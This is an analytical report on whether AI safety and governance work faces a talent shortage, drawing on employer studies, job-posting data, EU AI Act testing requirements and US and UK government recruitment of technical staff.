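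Job advertisements are a partial check on what employers say. A 2026 analysis of 3,654 AI safety and security posts on 80,000 Hours' job board counted the labels for each post's main skills. Policy appeared in 890 posts, paired with research in 414 and with management in 108. The published list of the most common pairs, the last of which appeared in 104 posts, does not include policy with software engineering or information security. Employers therefore seem to advertise fairly rarely for people who are both policy specialists and engineers. They may still want policy staff to have some technical knowledge, since the labels cover only the main skills and "research" can include technical research.

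The evidence is stronger for a shortage of experienced staff. In MATS's interviews, many organisations had the money to hire junior researchers but too few experienced people to supervise them, so they hired only those who could work almost independently. MATS found this mainly in technical research, but the same limit can also stop at least one large funder from hiring capable graduates. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving staff member writes that people straight out of university have done well as grantmakers there, but that it can take only so many of them before it needs more experienced managers.

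Open posts also skew towards senior staff. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Explicitly senior titles made up 46% of them, and 6%, or about four posts, were open to people early in their careers. However, a single-day count gives extra weight to posts that take a long time to fill. If organisations opened equal numbers of senior and junior posts, but senior posts took six months to fill and junior posts took two, three quarters of the posts open on any given day would be senior. The snapshot could therefore reflect employers' preferences, slow senior hiring, or both.

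Seniority cannot fully explain the shortage. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could stand in for the organisation's leaders on questions of strategy. Barnes's respondents did not want a decade of experience either.

A combination of skills fits the most evidence, and a little arithmetic shows how quickly each extra requirement reduces the pool. Suppose that 670 people apply for a post, that a fifth of them have worked in government, a fifth understand the technology, and a fifth have managed a team. If these qualities are independent, the number with all three is

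670 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 ≈ 5

If the employer also wants detailed knowledge of AI safety, which a fifth of applicants have, about one person is left. Dropping two of the four requirements and teaching those skills after hiring would raise the number to about 27. The true number of applicants who meet all four requirements could be lower than calculated, because time spent in one career leaves less time for another. Governance posts often add requirements unrelated to skill, such as citizenship, a security clearance, or living in Washington or Brussels.

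This explanation can fit nearly any vacancy, which is its weakness. Employers in the studies wanted different combinations of skills, including strategy with knowledge of institutions, technical understanding with government experience, and management with knowledge of AI safety. A manager who knows AI safety would not necessarily help an export-control agency. MATS's account is the most specific about policy work. John Teichman, who conducted its interviews, added in a comment that employers want people who can put broad ideas into effect in government, which requires technical knowledge, organisational judgement, and an ability to explain things to people without a technical background.

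### How much the accounts prove

Together, the four larger studies in the table draw on roughly 100 interviews, conversations and survey responses. These probably came from far fewer than 100 independent employers, because AI safety is a small field and the same leaders may have spoken to several researchers. None of the four studies reports how many respondents hired for governance.

Later accounts also repeat earlier ones, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears. 80,000 Hours cites two surveys on management posts, one of which is its own and quite possibly the same survey that Barnes reported. BlueDot Impact's event page *AI Safety Needs Generalists* refers to "two recent analyses" that reached the same diagnosis, then repeats almost word for word the contrast that Topaz and colleagues drew between research and other posts. The 2026 review, by its own account, relies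 heavily on a few prolific people and organisations, including MATS.

Most of the organisations behind the studies also offer a remedy. Topaz and colleagues used their findings to launch a three-month residency for future operations staff, and BlueDot's article ends by recommending its own free course. The operations inquiry was written by two people who were trying to move into the field themselves, and who acknowledged that this made them more likely to see a gap. MATS's finding on governance deserves somewhat more trust, because its interviewees most valued experience inside government, which a research fellowship like MATS does not mainly provide.

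The accounts also rarely show that a post stayed empty or went to a weaker candidate than the employer had sought. A post with between zero and five suitable applicants may still be filled, since one is enough if that person accepts. The clearest evidence of posts staying empty comes from a follow-up to the operations inquiry, *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026). It draws on 25 further interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 with organisations' leaders and people who match candidates to jobs. Some posts stayed open for months despite hundreds of applications, and one special projects post attracted 670.

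Employers caused part of the delay, as some preferred an empty post to the risk of hiring the wrong person. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totalling eight hours. At another organisation, the hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 people in a round who looked ready for the next stage. Applicants who look good on paper do not always perform well, and some with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in trials. Most of the applicants interviewed had responded to the earlier inquiry, so they may have had worse experiences than usual. Even so, their accounts suggest that some posts stay vacant because of how organisations select staff.

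Employers also disagree about how much a candidate must know about AI safety. Several of Barnes's respondents thought that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough for someone with one to three years of relevant work, except in technical research. But the non-research posts that Topaz and colleagues described required more knowledge than a BlueDot course gives. BlueDot's course on AI strategy takes 30 hours, so if that is enough, an employer could hire an experienced outsider and train them in the first week. Employers might still refuse because, as 80,000 Hours notes, senior staff sometimes have to make decisions on behalf of the leadership, and outsiders can misjudge what an organisation is trying to achieve. 80,000 Hours also reports that many staff feel too busy to train new colleagues. That reluctance is understandable in a small team, but it leaves posts vacant that outsiders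 could fill with training.

Pay is another possible cause. BlueDot Impact found that the organisations it spoke to, which had fewer than 50 staff, could not match the salaries of large technology companies and looked for people with other motives. 80,000 Hours warns experienced managers that they may earn more elsewhere. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* argues that investors and large foundations attract senior people with several years of job security, real power to make decisions and competitive pay, which the organisations they fund often cannot offer. On this view, many of the people employers cannot find do exist and would take the jobs on better terms. None of the employer studies compares the salaries of posts that filled quickly with those of posts that stayed open, so they cannot show how many vacancies higher pay would fill.

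Better pay would not help candidates whose experience employers fail to recognise. The operations inquiry found that people most often got these jobs through personal connections, and that hiring managers had trouble interpreting careers in government or consulting. One reader of the follow-up had worked in public health for more than 20 years, mostly for US federal, state and local government. Several people in AI safety had told this reader that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for the field.

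## What technical policy work requires

Employers who want people with technical understanding rarely specify what those people need to understand, or how well. Laws are a clearer guide, because each requirement creates work that somebody has to be able to do. Job advertisements show how employers divide that work into posts, though less reliably.

### Rules that relied on missing tools

In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared five government documents with the technical research of the time. They read the EU's AI Act, two American documents (the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI), and two Chinese regulations, one on recommendation algorithms and one on synthetic media. They picked out requirements about data, computing power, models and outputs, and asked whether anyone had the tools to meet or enforce them.

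AI policies often called for technical work that nobody yet knew how to do. The AI Act expects developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to look for bias in their data, but researchers had no agreed technical definition of fairness. The Act also presumes that a model is unusually capable, and applies stricter duties to it, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but regulators had no way to check whether a company was training such a model. The EU and the United States both wanted developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, but for many risks no test existed. Engineers had made progress in watermarking AI-generated content but still struggled to detect it when it carried no watermark.

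Better engineering can improve a watermark, but what counts as fair treatment of job applicants is partly a political question, so a government that hired only engineers would still be unable to settle it.

Reuel and colleagues also argued that governments need technical staff to set priorities, turn them into precise requirements, and enforce those requirements. They gave the example of the Boeing 737 crashes. Engineers at the US aviation regulator had not fully understood the flight-control software involved, and the regulator wrongly treated it as low-risk and examined it less closely.

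The paper has less evidence that governments were actually short of such people. It says that little was known about how prepared governments were, and it relies partly on US graduation data published in 2017, which showed that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government. Hiring would not have closed most of the gaps anyway, because a regulator could have recruited fifty machine-learning engineers in 2024 and still had no reliable test for many risks.

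Several of the rules have since changed. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The EU shelved the liability rules that the paper used to show why enforcement needs experts, according to The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* It also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. But the duty to test the most advanced models is in force, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

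### Technical AI governance

Research on these missing tools is now called technical AI governance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines it as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. "Technical" here covers mathematics, engineering and the physical sciences. The definition excludes work that only makes an AI system safer.

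The paper lists dozens of unsolved problems and matches them to seven backgrounds, including applied machine learning, cryptography and hardware engineering. It recommends that people who know machine learning work on making model tests more reliable, and that cryptographers and hardware engineers work on verifying a chip's location. An agency that advertises for "technical expertise" could therefore hire an excellent specialist who can't help with its problem. The paper doesn't claim that all these problems can be solved, and it lists research problems rather than jobs.

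The field has grown quickly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites a 2026 workshop on it at one of the main machine-learning conferences. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) screened 93,684 publication records from 2018 to April 2026 for work relevant to foreign policy. It describes rapid but uneven progress in making advanced AI systems measurable.

Some of the gaps from 2024 are still open. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) reports that critics doubt anyone can measure compliance with the AI Act while researchers lack agreed benchmarks for bias and for explaining how models work. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examined 12 tools that help companies work out their duties under the Act. Only four covered the article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, whose requirements are especially hard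 to turn into technical criteria.

Technical researchers can also misread the law. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), which turns parts of the AI Act into automatic software checks, corrects a mistake in its earlier version that technical writers had often made. They treated it as a serious gap that nobody can document every item in a huge training set. A lawyer could have told them that the Act asks only for a general description of the data and a summary from the developer of the underlying model.

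### Testing a model for a dangerous capability

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to test them for serious risks. For example, a company might have to find out whether its new model would help a moderately skilled criminal break into a hospital's computer network. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, describes one way to comply with the Act.

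| Step | Knowledge needed | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which models the rule covers | Both | Does 10²⁵ operations still pick out the most advanced models? |
| Describe the danger | Both | Who might attack, and what harm would follow? |
| Choose the tests | Machine learning and security | Does a good score predict success against a real network? |
| Draw out the model's full ability | Machine learning | Would better tools or more attempts raise the score? |
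| Choose outside testers | Both | Are they skilled, and are they independent of the company? |
| Decide how much risk is acceptable | Both | Does this result mean that the company must add safeguards? |
| Demand evidence from the company | Law | What may the regulator ask for, and by when? |
| Judge that evidence | Machine learning | Did the company test the model properly? |
| Impose a penalty | Law and politics | Will the decision survive a court challenge? |

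Even the first step needs one expert to estimate how much computing power future models will use and another who knows how the Commission can lawfully change the threshold. The independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it.

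Choosing tests of a model's hacking ability is mostly technical work. Developers often use hacking puzzles, but a model may solve one because the answer was in its training data, or fail one that hardly resembles a hospital network. Someone who has never built or run such tests could easily miss both problems.

Machine-learning knowledge matters most when judging whether the tests drew out everything the model can do, a process specialists call elicitation. Under the code, companies should at least match what a realistic attacker could do, for instance by giving the model extra tools, further training or more computing time. Testers should also have access to a version with as few safeguards as possible, because a refusal can otherwise be mistaken for an inability.

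The number of attempts alone can change the conclusion. If a model succeeds in a fraction *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 5%, the chance of at least one success is 23% for five attempts and 92% for fifty. A company could truthfully report a 5% success rate for a model that would nearly always get an attacker in if they kept trying. The formula exaggerates the danger if the model keeps failing for the same reason, or if a failed attempt alerts the hospital. Deciding how many attempts to allow therefore takes some knowledge of attackers as well as models. Attackers vary widely in technique, expertise and computing power, according to the UK's AI Security Institute.

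The code also calls for independent outside testers, but a company may go ahead without them if it can't find any, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. It must then take the added uncertainty into account. The AI Office is working out who would qualify. In July 2026 it and experts from 19 organisations discussed a system for scoring testers' skills and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Machine-learning specialists can judge the skills, but deciding whether a contract gives the company too much influence over the tester is closer to a lawyer's or an accountant's job.

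The code leaves each company to set and justify its own limits on acceptable risk. An engineer can estimate how much the model helps an attacker, but that estimate doesn't determine how much extra risk to hospitals the public should bear. Several of the code's requirements use "state of the art" as their standard, which also involves both legal and technical questions. Neither the Act nor the code explains what makes a safety practice state of the art, as The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) points out.

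Enforcement starts with lawyers, because each request for documents that the AI Office makes under Article 91 of the Act must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. If the answers are insufficient, the office can test the model under Article 92. It sent its first formal requests in August 2026, some of them about outside testing, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A technical specialist has to read the replies and notice problems, such as a company having run each test only once. Whether to impose a fine is again a legal and political decision. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

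Working on parts of the code requires hardly any knowledge of machine learning. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) uses ordinary legal methods, such as examining each rule's wording, purpose and legal context, to interpret the rules on who inside a company must manage risk. It also draws on good practice from other dangerous industries. A policy generalist with legal training could do much of this work.

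### Verifying how people use AI chips

Export rules and possible future treaties raise two technical questions about an AI chip, namely where it is and what it is doing. One way to check a chip's location is for a trusted server to send it a message and time the reply. Signals travel no faster than light, so a chip that replies after *t* seconds is at most

*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

away, where *c* is about 300,000 kilometres per second. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in Beijing. A slow reply proves very little, because the network may have delayed it. The method also fails if someone can copy the chip's secret key to a different machine, which is why it needs cryptographers and hardware engineers.

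Finding out what a chip is doing takes a wide range of skills, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists five relevant backgrounds. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a cluster of 10,000 chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. An inspector who sees the cluster running for a month still has to work out whether it trained one large model, trained ten models that each fell well below the threshold, or answered customers' questions.

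Policymakers have to decide who may inspect the chips and what happens when one stops responding. They also have to prevent abuse, since the monitoring system could be used to spy on legitimate users. Many have not asked whether the technology works. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys the main policies that rely on controlling chips or computing power, and finds that they assume the technical means exist without showing that they do. Anil, the fictional engineer at the export-control agency, could probably recognise such an assumption in a draft rule, although he could not design a tamper-proof chip.

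### What vacancies ask for

Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) is the largest count of relevant vacancies. It covers postings on 80,000 Hours' job board from March 2023 to March 2026, and shows that employers seldom advertise for policy specialists who are also engineers. Zurek counted the board's skill labels and sorted employers by type, partly by looking for words such as "university" in their names. Leadership posts were identified by words such as "director" in the title.

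About 24% of the posts had the policy label, 21% had software engineering and 19% had information security. In total, 1,210 posts, or 33%, had at least one of the two technical labels, not counting technical research. The policy label marks a skill and does not mean that the employer wanted experience in government.

The figures for public institutions depend heavily on the AI Security Institute, which placed 215 of their 386 advertisements. The institute asked for software engineering in a third of its posts, compared with 12% at other public institutions. Most public bodies on the board therefore advertised mainly for policy and research skills, though their work may have needed engineers. The large AI companies asked for information security in nearly half their posts and for policy in 14%.

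The analysis contains little on seniority. Leadership posts made up just under 10% of the total, and 34% of them listed policy skills, compared with 3% that listed software engineering. Zurek did not classify the other posts by experience. In the much smaller *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, 11 of the 69 posts stated a minimum number of years of experience, with a median of four.

The board is also limited to jobs that 80,000 Hours thinks can help reduce the largest risks from AI, according to its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, which acknowledges that the organisation surely makes some mistakes in choosing and labelling them. Ordinary compliance jobs at banks or hospitals would mostly not appear, although many now involve AI rules.

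### Technical and junior advertisements compared

Individual job advertisements give more detail than labels. Three recent examples of technical hiring come from RAND, a US research organisation that advises government; GovAI's *Research Fellow*, a post that includes technical governance among its subjects; and the AI Security Institute's *Current openings*.

CivAI's junior policy analyst, based in Berkeley or Washington, DC, will write for congressional offices. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's junior policy analyst will work on competition and generative AI. J-PAL, a poverty research centre at MIT, advertised a junior policy post on AcademicJobs, and a job board called *Jobs* listed a junior associate post at the AI Policy Network in Washington.

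| Post | Experience | Technical knowledge | Other skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, technical policy | Bachelor's degree; associate or specialist level | How developers build, test and secure AI | Quantitative or legal analysis |
| GovAI, research fellow | Substantial research experience | Depends on the subject | Research |
| AI Security Institute, chemical and biological risks | Senior | Software engineering | Not stated in the list |
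| CivAI, policy analyst | One to five years in policy | Background in AI, technology, security or similar | Memos, tracking bills, building relationships |
| Knight-Georgetown Institute, policy analyst | Not stated in the summary | Enough to explain technical research | Policy writing |
| J-PAL, AI and development policy | Bachelor's degree and two years' work | Basic understanding of machine learning | Economics and statistics |
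| AI Policy Network, junior associate | Entry level | None in the listing | Policy |

The two groups overlap more than their titles suggest. RAND accepts degrees in law, philosophy and international relations as well as machine learning, so Clara, the invented graduate in international relations, could apply if she learned how companies train and test AI systems. Three of the four junior posts also expect some technical understanding. The groups differ most clearly at the AI Security Institute, where the specific openings are for roles such as senior software engineer and engineering lead.

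Some well-paid policy posts require no technical skill. Mozilla's *AI Policy Manager* (2026), advertised in December 2026 at $116,000 to $183,000 a year, requires five to seven years of policy or research experience and clear writing. A junior policy generalist would lack the experience for that job, however much machine learning they had studied.

Advertisements are an imperfect measure of what employers need, because they often describe an ideal candidate. Palisade Research expects the successful applicant for its *Regulatory and Legal Policy Expert* post to have many but not all of the listed qualifications, and encourages people from other fields to apply. At least four of the AI Security Institute's eight openings in October 2026 were invitations to express interest, which may not correspond to a vacancy. Employers also fill many senior posts through their contacts without advertising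 them.

Advertisements also do not show who got the job. IAPS's *International Strategy Research Role OR Research Manager* covers four ranks, with salaries from $61,000 to $130,000, so the same advertisement could lead to a junior or a senior appointment. The Legal 500's *Finding AI Governance Talent* (2026), a recruiter's account of one search, describes a technology company that wanted lawyers who also understood technology and risk, to check its uses of AI against its own policies. Few candidates had this combination. The recruiter put forward people mainly from privacy and risk management, and the company trained its consultants thoroughly before they began.

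### How much technical knowledge a post needs

The most basic useful skill is following a technical briefing. For example, someone with this skill can understand a finding that a model broke into a test network in 5% of attempts, and explain to a legislator why that might matter. Most legislative aides, communications staff and junior policy analysts need this much. The Knight-Georgetown post seems to need a little more, since its holder has to read the research itself.

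Questioning an expert is much harder. It means asking how many attempts the company allowed, what tools the model had, and whether the testers counted refusals as failures. Officials who set thresholds, lead investigations or draft export rules need this ability, as do think-tank staff who advise them on technical rules. Without it, they have to rely on the company's own experts, who have an interest in the answer. An engineering degree does not guarantee this ability, as the aviation regulator's engineers showed with the Boeing software.

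Original technical analysis means designing a better test, finding out why a model failed, or showing that a chip's location check can be fooled. Engineers at the AI Security Institute, outside testers and researchers on chip verification need to be able to do this, and few policy generalists could do it after a short course. For testing teams, the EU code suggests qualifications such as a doctorate, a widely used test of their own design, or three years' work in a relevant field. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for its July workshop sought people with experience of attacking models to find weaknesses, measuring how much models help their users, and examining models' internal workings.

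The combination of technical understanding and government experience that employers described in interviews is closest to the ability to question an expert and know what an agency can do with the answer. That ability is probably also the hardest to see on an application form. A writing sample can show that someone followed the research, and publications or software can show original analysis, but good questions asked in a meeting usually leave no public record.

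## Governments' attempts to recruit technical staff

Governments publish how many people they employ and announce how many they want, so their records are a more direct test of a shortage than employers' descriptions of ideal candidates. But a government post can be vacant for several reasons. Nobody suitable may have applied at the salary offered, or a suitable applicant may have taken another job while the agency was still doing the paperwork. The legislature may never have funded the post, or the agency may have frozen or abolished it. More qualified people would help if nobody suitable had applied, but not if the post had no funding.

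### Technology staff who left the US government in 2025

Between 20 January and 31 December 2025, 19,519 people left federal jobs in IT management, computer science, computer engineering, data science and telecommunications, according to official data reported in Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026). The net loss was 17,228, so agencies hired about 2,300 people into these jobs, or one for every eight or nine who left.

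Layoffs account for only about 450 of the departures. Many of the others retired, resigned or took the deferred resignation offer, which gave employees some months of full pay without work if they agreed to leave. Across all occupations, 141,084 employees took it, according to *Workforce Changes* from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. Many former employees dispute that they left voluntarily. Some told Nextgov/FCW that managers had threatened to lay them off if they refused the offer.

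Agencies did not try to refill most of these posts. *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026) reports an analysis which found that, by August 2026, agencies had replaced 20,600 of the people who took deferred resignation. OPM disputed the findings and pointed out that about 85% of those who left had not been replaced, but the analysis implies roughly the same figure.

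The IRS, the tax agency, lost 29% of its IT staff in a year and reassigned another 13%, or 1,143 people, to other work in its chief operating officer's department, according to an inspector general's report described in FedScoop's *IRS IT department has shrunk 42% under Trump*. IRS officials said the restructuring brought technical work closer to the agency's mission. But an agency that could not find enough technical staff would be unlikely to move more than a thousand of them to other work.

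Federal hiring has only partly recovered. In *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, Haddad (2026) calculates from OPM data that the government made about 81,000 permanent hires in 2025, compared with a usual 167,000, and that hiring was still about a quarter below normal from January to August 2026. The Treasury made about 200 permanent hires in those eight months, when it would usually make more than 6,000, so few outsiders could have got a permanent job there, however well qualified.

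These figures include very few technical policy staff. Most of the people who left presumably maintained tax, payroll and benefits systems, and the occupational categories in the count do not distinguish people who test AI models or draft export rules from people who run help desks. The smaller agencies that do such policy work also shrank. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the main federal office for testing AI models, lost 15% of its staff, according to APS News (2026). The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that none of those who left NIST did so through a completed layoff.

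The director of OPM, Scott Kupor, told Nextgov/FCW that the government had lacked critical technology skills for years before this administration. That may well be true. The previous administration also ran a drive to recruit AI specialists, which hired about 250 people in a year. But the cuts make the current number of technical staff a much less reliable guide to how many people would take the jobs.

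### The US Tech Force

In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management launched the US Tech Force, which recruits mainly early-career technologists for terms of up to two years. It aimed to recruit 1,000 people for the first cohort. Most would enter at a fairly senior civil service grade with salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025).

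More than 35,000 people had expressed interest in Tech Force by January, Kupor said in Nextgov/FCW's *Trump's Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026), though far fewer completed an application. OPM screened the applicants and sent agencies shared lists from which any agency could hire. By April the first three lists held just over 700 names, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. The later figures in the table come from FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

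| Date | Stage | People |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Had expressed interest | over 35,000 |
| About the start of February 2026 | Had applied | 6,000 |
| April 2026 | On lists sent to agencies | just over 700 |
| May 2026 | Hired | about 200 |
| May 2026 | Working | 10 |
| June 2026 | Working | about 60 |
| November 2026 | Working | about 500 |

In May, about 190 people had been hired for the Tech Force but had not yet started, and only ten members were at work. The Treasury's chief information officer, Sam Corcos, had announced in April that he had recruited more than 100 people from what was "likely the strongest pool of technical talent ever assembled in government". Nearly all of his recruits must still have been waiting to start in May. The delay at that point came after agencies had selected the people they wanted.

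Recruitment may have been difficult at some stages. The first three lists were too short to fill 1,000 posts even if everyone on them had accepted. OPM has not said whether the applicants left off them failed its assessment, wanted different work or were waiting for a later list. It was already planning a separate cybersecurity list because agencies had asked for one. A spokesperson told FedScoop in November that the programme would still reach its goal.

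The Tech Force received 6,000 applications for 1,000 places, or six per place, while GovAI's three-month fellowship received more than 220 per place in 2025. The two pools are not very comparable, since GovAI recruits from much of the world and many of its applicants apply for several fellowships, but the difference is large given that the Tech Force pays a full salary for two years. The Tech Force seems to have had enough technical candidates to choose among them, but nothing like the surplus that research fellowships attract.

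The Tech Force is also a limited test of the shortage in AI governance. Much of its work is modernising old government systems, and its published list of projects does not include testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, as *US Tech Force*, from the legal think tank Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), points out. Someone who can rebuild a benefits website may not know how to evaluate an AI model. The programme is also aimed mainly at people early in their careers, whereas the employers interviewed about AI governance mostly wanted people with experience. In August 2026 OPM told all agencies to aim for at least 33% of external hires to be early-career workers (Newhouse 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

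If the programme recruited 1,000 people a year and all of them served two years, it would level off at 2,000 members, enough to replace about 12% of the government's net loss of technology staff in 2025. By June 2026 that loss had narrowed only to about 16,700, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026).

### How hiring rules reduce the pool

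Ordinary federal hiring takes about 100 days, according to LawAI. The Tech Force uses a special authority that lets agencies skip steps such as formally rating and ranking applicants. But many posts also need a security clearance, which takes the average new employee two to six months or more. Clearance for the intelligence agencies, which often add a polygraph test, can take a year or longer.

Delay matters because candidates go on looking for work. Suppose that a tenth of those still interested accept another job each month. After *m* months the share remaining is

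0.9^*m*

About 71% of candidates remain after 100 days, and 38% remain if a six-month clearance follows. The best candidates probably receive other offers soonest, so those who remain would be weaker on average. A hiring manager who saw only the remaining candidates could sincerely report that good applicants were hard to find.

The Presidential Management Fellows programme, which closed in 2025, lost candidates in a similar way. It selected promising graduates from many disciplines, and agencies then decided whom to hire. Over its last ten years, an average of half its finalists never got a federal job. LawAI suggests that slow hiring led some to give up, and that the $8,000 fee agencies owed OPM for each finalist deterred them from hiring. The programme had 825 finalists in 2024, so about 400 vetted candidates could go unplaced in a year. Agencies must also fund Tech Force members from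 their own budgets.

Some clearance delays are avoidable. Agencies can grant an interim clearance, which lets a person start work while the investigation continues. LawAI finds that agencies use this option unevenly, possibly because they overestimate the risk that final clearance will be denied. Clearances for political appointees have sometimes taken days.

Veterans' preference, which requires agencies to give qualified veterans priority over other applicants, can also determine who gets considered. Pete Waterman directs FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services, and wanted to hire 15 specialists for two-year terms. Applications for the first four posts opened on 4 May 2026. He expected to judge applicants on their cloud security experience but learned that his human resources department would at first review only veterans, according to MeriTalk's *FedRAMP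 Cybersecurity Service Accepts First Employee Amid Hiring Challenges*. By late July he had made one offer, and the only person who had started was on loan from another agency.

Waterman complained on LinkedIn that the Tech Force had also required his office to make offers to all the veterans before considering anyone else. His agency, the General Services Administration, put him on leave and condemned his remarks as disparaging to veterans, who make up about 30% of its staff, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP director put on admin leave after veterans’ hiring preference comments*. Applications had opened less than 12 weeks earlier, not long by federal standards. But any survey of employers would have counted these posts as hard to fill, even though Waterman did not yet know how good most of the applicants were.

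Conflict-of-interest rules are another obstacle for people who already work for technology companies. Federal employees may not take outside pay or make decisions that would unduly benefit them financially, and many engineers hold company shares that they will not fully own for several more years. Kupor said that Tech Force members would not have to sell their shares, but ethics officials may still need to review each case, and their conclusions can change when someone moves to a new project. LawAI expects the rules to matter most for the experienced managers whom the Tech Force hopes to borrow from companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI, because they have the most to lose.

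Citizenship and location further reduce the number of candidates. A foreign researcher at an American AI company may be excellent at testing models but ineligible for most federal jobs. A qualified citizen may not want to move a family to Washington for two years. Formal credentials seem to matter less, at least in the newer programmes. Horizon, for example, accepts self-taught expertise.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

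The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the office at NIST that tests advanced AI models. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff need to know both machine learning and government, a combination that employers describe as rare.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that recruiting for government was difficult in general and harder still for specialists in testing models, who could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to bring in such specialists for limited terms and agreed that it needed more money to do so, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

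Congress gave CAISI $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years. A loan from a government technology fund raised the total to about $15 million, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer. A bill before the House would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it.

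With a fixed budget, low pay and a lack of posts are the same problem. Suppose CAISI spends two thirds of $10 million on staff, and each specialist costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and office space. It can afford 22 people. If it has to spend $500,000 on each to compete with AI companies, it can afford only 13. These costs are invented, but they show why a small office might keep salaries low and accept vacancies, or raise salaries and advertise fewer posts. It would have too few testers either way, but its recruitment records would show a shortage only if it kept salaries low.

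CAISI has nevertheless attracted very good people. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that many observers think the office has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, became director. The White House removed him four days later, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

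One of the most senior technical posts in American AI policy has been vacant for much of 2026, although a qualified person had accepted it. Other experts will have noticed what happened to him, and may also have noticed that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. A researcher who joins for two years and cannot publish has little to show the next employer.

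In October the news site The Information reported that three senior officials would move from CAISI to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made. The move could make the work more attractive, since CAISI's staff apparently had little influence on the decision to restrict an Anthropic model they had tested earlier in the year. It could also worry people who want their findings to be independent of politics.

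### Britain and the European Union

The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work to CAISI and is much larger. According to Transformer, it has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press puts the British budget at about eight times CAISI's basic $10 million. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

The institute therefore has up to twice as much money per employee. Some of that pays for the large amount of computing power needed to test models, rather than salaries, but better equipment also gives researchers a reason to join. Its results suggest that it has hired capable people. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their leading models in 2026 list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Some of that difference may reflect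 the American limits on publication, or the companies' choice of what to mention.

The institute's many job advertisements show steady demand for technical staff. They don't show whether it struggled to fill the posts, because a fast-growing institute would advertise a lot even if it filled every post at once. It listed few openings in October 2026, so it probably did not have many funded posts empty then, unless it was also recruiting privately.

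The European Union began enforcing the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models in August 2026 with a team of 36, Stan reported. The safety code was drafted with 5 to 15 companies in mind, which would mean roughly two to seven officials per company. The officials also have other work, and some are presumably lawyers or administrators. They could not examine each model closely if hundreds passed the threshold.

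The Commission's team may be small because it had money for only 36 posts, or because it had more posts and could not fill them. To tell which, one would need to know how many posts had funding, how long each stayed open and how many candidates turned down an offer. The same information would settle the question for the British institute.

### Horizon's rapid-response programme

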